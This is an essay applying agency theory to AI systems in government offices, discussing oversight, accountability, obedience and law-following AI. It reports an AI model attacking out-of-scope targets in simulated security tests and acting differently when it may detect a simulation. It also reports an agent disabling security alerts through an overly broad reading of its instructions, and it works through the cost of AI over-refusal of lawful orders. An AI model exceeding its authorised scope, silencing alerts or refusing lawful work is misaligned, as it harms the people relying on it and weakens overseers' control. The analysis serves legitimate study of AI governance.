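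Frequent questions use up the director's time. If the system asks for approval five times per file and each request takes her two minutes, she loses half of the 20 minutes it was supposed to save. She may then start approving requests without reading them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would keep formal authority over the claims while the system had real authority.

OpenAI faced the same trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. Training a model to push through obstacles makes it more useful when the obstacle is a badly named file, but more dangerous when the obstacle is a limit that somebody set on purpose. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain acknowledging the difficulty: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

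Written limits may not be enough for such a model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulated security exercises, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

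In some runs, the model attacked unlisted targets even though the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its scope, then went ahead because it considered the action harmless or thought nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Clearer instructions would not fix those cases, because the model had already recognized the limit. However, the institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that the model could have acted differently because it was aware of the simulation. A model may take an attack less seriously when it detects that its targets are imaginary, so the percentages are a poor guide to real use. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

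An AI subordinate can also do damage by reading an instruction too broadly. Infobae reports an internal case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office messaging service. The agent concluded that this included security alerts and switched them off. It could do so without breaking any permission because it had been given too much access. An agent without access to the alert settings could not have changed them.

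In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, under the new version, models should work out what people intend and value instead of simply following instructions literally. The company said its models do not yet fully reflect this. A caseworker who works to rule would fail the new standard, and so, presumably, would the agent that silenced the alerts. But a system that interprets its instructions freely has more discretion, so the director depends more on its guesses about what she wants.

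According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revision also moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the level that only OpenAI can set to one that users can explicitly override. The practical effect may be small, because users could already authorise many side effects. Still, a director who tells the system to clear the queue "whatever the consequences" might remove a safeguard that she assumed only the developer could change.

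## Accountability and obedience when government offices use AI systems

Official records suggest that few government offices yet let an AI system clear a queue of claims on its own. The fullest record is an April 2026 inventory from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises US federal agencies for the president. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the list from OMB's file, puts only 56 of those uses under benefits processing.

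These totals are inexact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) starts from a higher figure for 2024, so it finds growth of 69% rather than 105%. It attributes some of that growth to clearer reporting rules. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or piloted, while AI Analytics counts 1,480. AI Analytics lists another 338 uses without a stage, which is exactly the difference, so the larger total probably includes them.

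The inventory is also incomplete. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempted the Defense Department and let other agencies report ordinary commercial software in aggregate. A caseworker's use of an office chatbot to draft a refusal may therefore not appear as a separate entry.

Benefits departments elsewhere describe fairly modest uses. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. The department says its staff will always decide the selected cases, but it keeps some of the model's criteria secret. Australia's Department of Social Services, whose lawyers had doubted Robodebt, says its AI tools have no direct contact with the public and a person checks everything they produce. This account comes from a machine-written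 summary of the department's statement in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, and nobody outside the department seems to have audited the statement.

Some governments plan to go much further. The United Arab Emirates has set a target for moving public services to AI agents, and Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, announced in 2025 that it would have an "AI-native" government by 2027. These targets are poor evidence of what the governments' offices do now.

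### Three delegations in one refusal

An office can lose track of who decided a claim long before it automates all its work. *Principal–agent issues when governments embrace AI agents* (2026), an article in *Public Money and Management*, distinguishes three kinds of delegation: from an official to an AI system, from a senior official to a junior one who uses such a system, and from a government to the firm that develops it. In each, hidden information and differing goals can create gaps in accountability.

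A single refusal can involve all three. Suppose the benefits office receives 700 claims a day. It used to employ 100 caseworkers, who decided seven each, but now employs 20, who each sign 35 decisions drafted by an AI system. Reading a draft carefully takes an hour, and a caseworker with a seven-hour day has 12 minutes for each. Say one draft in ten is wrong. If he spends the day correcting seven drafts and signs the other 28 unread, he will sign 2.8 wrong decisions on average.

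The error rate with the system is 8%, slightly lower than the 10% that careful caseworkers managed without it, so claimants as a group may be no worse off. But when a claimant appeals a refusal, the caseworker can say that the system wrote it and that he had no time to read the file.

Having this excuse also changes what he does when he suspects a mistake. Let $q$ be the chance, in his judgment, that a draft is wrong. If he signs a wrong draft he can blame the system, and loses only 20. If he overrules a correct one he has nobody else to blame, and loses 100. He overrules the draft only if

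$$20q>100(1-q),\quad\text{that is, if } q>83\%.$$

If both mistakes cost him the same, he would overrule it whenever he thought it more likely wrong than right.

A caseworker signs a refusal drafted by an AI system, and his supervisor sees that it cites every medical letter. Full reasons used to be some evidence that a caseworker had read the file. The system writes equally full reasons for a file that nobody has read, so by Holmström's informativeness principle they are no longer informative about the caseworker's care. The supervisor can point out that the reasons looked sound and that he signed them, while he can answer that she expected 35 signatures a day.

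The director can say that she bought the system from an experienced supplier and cannot examine the model. The supplier can reply that the office chose the settings and that the contract required an official to check each draft. Both may be telling the truth. This situation is probably common in the United States, since Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies reported who did the development.

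Official categories can provide another excuse. American agencies have to document testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, meaning those whose output is the principal basis for a decision. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer marked as high-impact in 2025. For more than half of them, agencies said the system did not form the principal basis. A director could give the same reason because a caseworker signs every decision, even though the caseworker treats the AI's draft as the decision. Over 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether those safeguards exist.

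Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands was to judge each official by what he contributed and what he could have known. This still works here if the director applies it fairly, but she may be tempted to discipline the caseworker for all 2.8 errors because his is the only signature. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who is blamed for a system he could not control.

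### Michigan's fraud findings

An older American case shows how long settling responsibility can take. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. It followed fixed rules and was little like a modern AI model, but it did decide cases. The program looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and like Robodebt it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks when they had not worked. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and treated silence as fraud. The agency could demand the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and it collected by taking tax refunds and wages.

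For almost two years the program made many of these findings without human review. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of them and reversed 93%. Its fuller review in 2017 also covered cases in which an employee had played some part.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share the agency found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

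Fraud findings made with human involvement were wrong about half as often as those made without it, although the cases that reached employees may have differed from the rest. Even so, nearly half of the findings that a person helped make were wrong. A rule requiring a person to take part in each decision would still have left Michigan with thousands of false accusations.

Few individuals faced consequences. The state moved the agency's director to another post in 2017. Claimants sued officials and suppliers, and in 2019 a federal appeals court let their claims against some of the officials proceed, without deciding whether those officials were liable. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could seek money from the state for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. Later that year, nine years after the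 program started, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, paid with public money.

### What people make of it

Claimants and voters are principals too, at the far end of the chain. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, used agency theory to predict what would trouble them about handing public work to AI systems. They identified three tensions, none of which requires the system to have interests of its own:

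1. Assessability is whether anyone can understand how the system reached a decision.
2. Dependency is whether the government could still take the work back. If the benefits office switched its system off, the 20 remaining caseworkers could decide 140 of the day's 700 claims, and the backlog would grow by 560 a day. The supplier knows this when the contract comes up for renewal.
3. Contestability is whether people can effectively challenge a decision, which they cannot do if the same system also screens their appeals.

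Wuttke and colleagues expected governments to adopt AI for its early benefits and discover these costs later, a pattern they call "failure by success". To test how the public would react, they ran an online experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government might handle taxes, welfare benefits and risk assessment in bail decisions. Each description showed either officials doing the work slowly, an AI system doing it faster and more cheaply, or the same AI system with an added paragraph about one of the three tensions. Respondents then rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt people were losing control over government decisions.

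| What the description said | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| An AI system does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| The same, and nobody can tell how it decides | 5.43 |
| The same, and the government cannot go back | 5.43 |
| The same, and people can hardly challenge it | 5.36 |

Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when people read only about the benefits. It fell below 3.21 when they also read about any of the tensions, and about two-thirds or slightly more of those readers wanted the state to use less AI.

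The last three rows of the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because the added paragraphs were alarming. One ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and in another, experts warned that the state had become dangerously dependent. No group read an equally grim account of an office run by people, such as the one behind Robodebt, so the experiment cannot separate dislike of AI from dislike of offices that ignore appeals. Almost any theory would also predict that people object to decisions they cannot challenge.

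The description in the second row contained no warnings, and people who read it trusted the government more but felt they had less control over it. The extra trust may have come from faster refunds and lower costs, since the officials in the comparison were slow and made mistakes. Better service evidently did not reassure people about control. The respondents were judging imaginary offices, and people who receive a refusal from a real one may react differently.

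### Systems that never refuse

So far the trouble has been that a system may depart from what its superiors want. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, worry about a system that does exactly what they want. Their argument, which concerns the US government, has roughly five steps:

1. Unless somebody takes countermeasures, advances in AI will strengthen the president against Congress and the courts. The executive acts as one body and has the most uses for AI. It is also easier to control data centres and models from the centre than to control the skills of a whole workforce.
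2. Human officials sometimes resist unlawful orders. The law protects those who refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute those who comply, and officials have moral and political commitments of their own.
3. Officials also expose abuse. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and of the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside spoke up.
4. Future AI agents could do much of these officials' work without facing any of the same pressures. By default, developers will optimise them for obedience and engineer them to keep government secrets.
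5. A president could then have unlawful orders carried out with less resistance and a smaller risk of exposure. Fast, coordinated systems might also finish the job before a court could stop them, or hide the fact that the government was behind it.

The steps about resistance and exposure depend partly on numbers. Suppose a minister orders the benefits office to refuse claims unlawfully, and each caseworker has an independent 5% chance of exposing the order. With $n$ caseworkers, the chance that at least one does so is

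$$1-0.95^{\,n}.$$

If each person in an office independently has a 5% chance of reporting an improper order, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 99% with 100 caseworkers, 64% with 20, and 23% if five people run the whole office with AI agents. Adding more copies of the AI system would not raise that chance if they all reacted alike, because either every copy would report the order or none would.

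The calculation overstates how much of a check human officials provide. Their chances of speaking up are not independent, because each of them can see what happened to the last person who objected. Many people knew of the legal doubts about Robodebt, and the scheme still ran for years. A leak also achieves little unless someone outside is willing to act on it.

The fourth step is doubtful for a different reason. Developers train commercial models to decline some requests, so a government and its suppliers would have to choose to make a system obedient. O'Keefe and colleagues have good reason to expect that choice, because every principal in this theory would like a subordinate who obeys. Current systems are not perfectly obedient, as GPT-6 Astra demonstrated when it attacked targets outside its instructions, but a system that exceeds its authority is not more likely to refuse an abuse of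 authority.

### In favour of obedience

There is a reasonable case for doing what governments want. Schmitz and Bryson recall Weber's ideal official, who carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". If voters elect a government that promised to make disability benefits easier to obtain, an unelected caseworker who disapproves and keeps refusing claims is overruling the voters. In Williamson's example, 41% of a minister's intentions were lost over five handovers, and most of what is lost in this way is lawful policy.

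Obedient systems could also treat people more equally. Two claimants with the same condition may now get different answers because one caseworker is a zealot and the other avoids risk. A system that follows one set of instructions would decide both claims the same way, even if it sometimes decided both wrongly. It would also have no reason to skim the last file to get home sooner. O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this. They disagree among themselves about how much government should use AI, and they grant that there are real benefits when a president can carry out his programme more effectively.

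A system that can refuse orders has discretion, because it must decide which ones to refuse. Suppose officials give a system 10,000 instructions, of which ten are unlawful, and the system judges lawfulness correctly 98% of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also refuse about 200 lawful instructions, so roughly 95% of its refusals will be mistakes. Officials make such mistakes too, but a caseworker's mistake affects only his own cases, while a model that misreads a statute would repeat the mistake in every office that uses it.

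### Following the law over orders

O'Keefe and Winter had already proposed an answer with other co-authors in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argued that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, whatever their principals tell them. This limits the system's discretion, since it would apply legislatures' rules and not its own view of good policy.

The proposal works best where the law is plain. An instruction to forge a claimant's signature is easy to classify as illegal. Robodebt was harder, because the Cabinet paper stated that no new legislation was necessary, while the department's lawyers had advised that it was. If a law-following system had been given both documents, it would have had to choose between them.

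A more modest version would refuse the plain cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person. In the example above, officials would have to review about 210 instructions in 10,000, which seems manageable. The choice of reviewer then matters a great deal, because a lawyer whose job depends on the minister may approve whatever the minister is known to want. This is a familiar effect of too much accountability to one superior. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the same problem in asking whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, needs reform so that biased opinions cannot clear harmful uses of AI.

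Governments and suppliers have already fought over who sets the limits on how AI systems are used. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company challenged in court. Brookings relays press reports that the military had also used Claude indirectly, through a contract with another firm, Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

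In terms of agency theory, each side had a point. A supplier that forbids lawful uses is restricting an elected government, and voters cannot remove its executives. But in practice, "any lawful use" means any use that the government's own lawyers call lawful, at least until a court rules. Congress could settle such questions better than either party by writing the exceptions into the rules for buying AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest studying how far Congress could go in setting such rules. They also ask how anyone would confirm that a purchased system has no "backdoor" that makes it behave lawlessly under certain conditions.

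Some limits do not require the AI system to make legal judgments. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against governing software through incentives and penalties, as one would a person. They would rely partly on application programming interfaces, the fixed channels through which one program can ask another to do something. For example, the state's payment system could reject any debt-recovery request that lacks a tribunal decision number. An obedient AI subordinate could not get around this check, however firmly a minister instructed it. The protection works only if the minister does not also control the payment system.

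### Reporting to the legislature

Another possibility is to let the system obey but make sure somebody else finds out. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI alert Congress to suspected abuses, send running updates to particular committees, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. They pose these as research questions and do not claim to know that such measures would work.

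An alarm has an advantage over a refusal when most suspicions are mistaken. If the system in the example wrongly reports 200 lawful instructions, committee staff waste some time, but the lawful policies continue. The elected government stays in charge of its staff, and the legislature learns what the government is doing. An automatic alarm also has no career to lose, unlike the officials who kept quiet about Robodebt.

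Somebody still has to read the alerts. With 20 false alerts for each true one, legislators may come to ignore them, and in Gailmard's model each committee may leave the work to another. Members of the president's party might prefer not to know. Alerts could also disclose military secrets or claimants' medical records, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues raise the idea of a separate AI auditor that would check a system without revealing sensitive material. Officials who know that a system reports to Congress can give their most questionable instructions to a different system or to each other. A legislature would have to require the alarm in every system an agency buys, and even then the alarm could not cover what officials say to each other in person.

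### Keeping officials who can answer for decisions

Schmitz and Bryson rely on people as the safeguard. They define a moral agent as someone others can hold responsible, which requires responding reliably to penalties. Penalties work on officials because they care about their rank, freedom and limited time alive. Developers can make an AI system respond to penalties, but they or an intruder can just as easily remove the response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. Switching off a faulty system may be sensible, but it does not punish the system. An office that blames the system creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, where responsibility disappears because people have assigned it to something that cannot bear it.

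They propose three rules for a government that introduces AI:

1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that the system affects. The people on those lines need real discretion as well as something to lose, since a person with only the latter is a crumple zone.
2. Make sure that people can verify whether the system is working correctly.
3. Introduce AI only where it harms neither of a bureaucracy's two purposes, which are carrying out legislation faithfully and providing long-term stability.

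The third rule addresses the worry about obedience. Schmitz and Bryson follow the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argued that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another, and that this variety produces stability. Schmitz and Bryson warn that widespread use of one model could reduce the variety, and that the bureaucracy might then be much less able to resist extreme policies. They acknowledge a trade-off, since an office that adapts instantly to new legislation will adapt just as quickly to bad legislation. But they think most public offices are inefficient enough that they could get better at either adapting or resisting without getting worse at the other.

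Their second rule is harder to follow than they suggest. They say that officials can always judge a system by its inputs and outputs without understanding its internal workings. That is true of their example, a system that marks where two documents disagree. But when a system assesses whether a claimant is too ill to work, officials may only be able to verify its answer by deciding the claim again.

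The benefits office could do this for some claims. If 30% of the drafts are refusals, there are 210 a day, and 30 caseworkers could decide them all from scratch at seven a day each. Five more could reread a random 35 of the approvals, because few people complain about money they receive in error. The office would need 35 caseworkers instead of the original 100. Each would have time to read the files he signed, so the director could fairly ask him to explain his decisions. By the earlier calculation, 35 people would also have an 83% chance of exposing an unlawful order.

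However, this office has only 20 caseworkers left and would have to hire 15 more and teach them the work the system has been doing. Real departments may be reducing human involvement instead. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).
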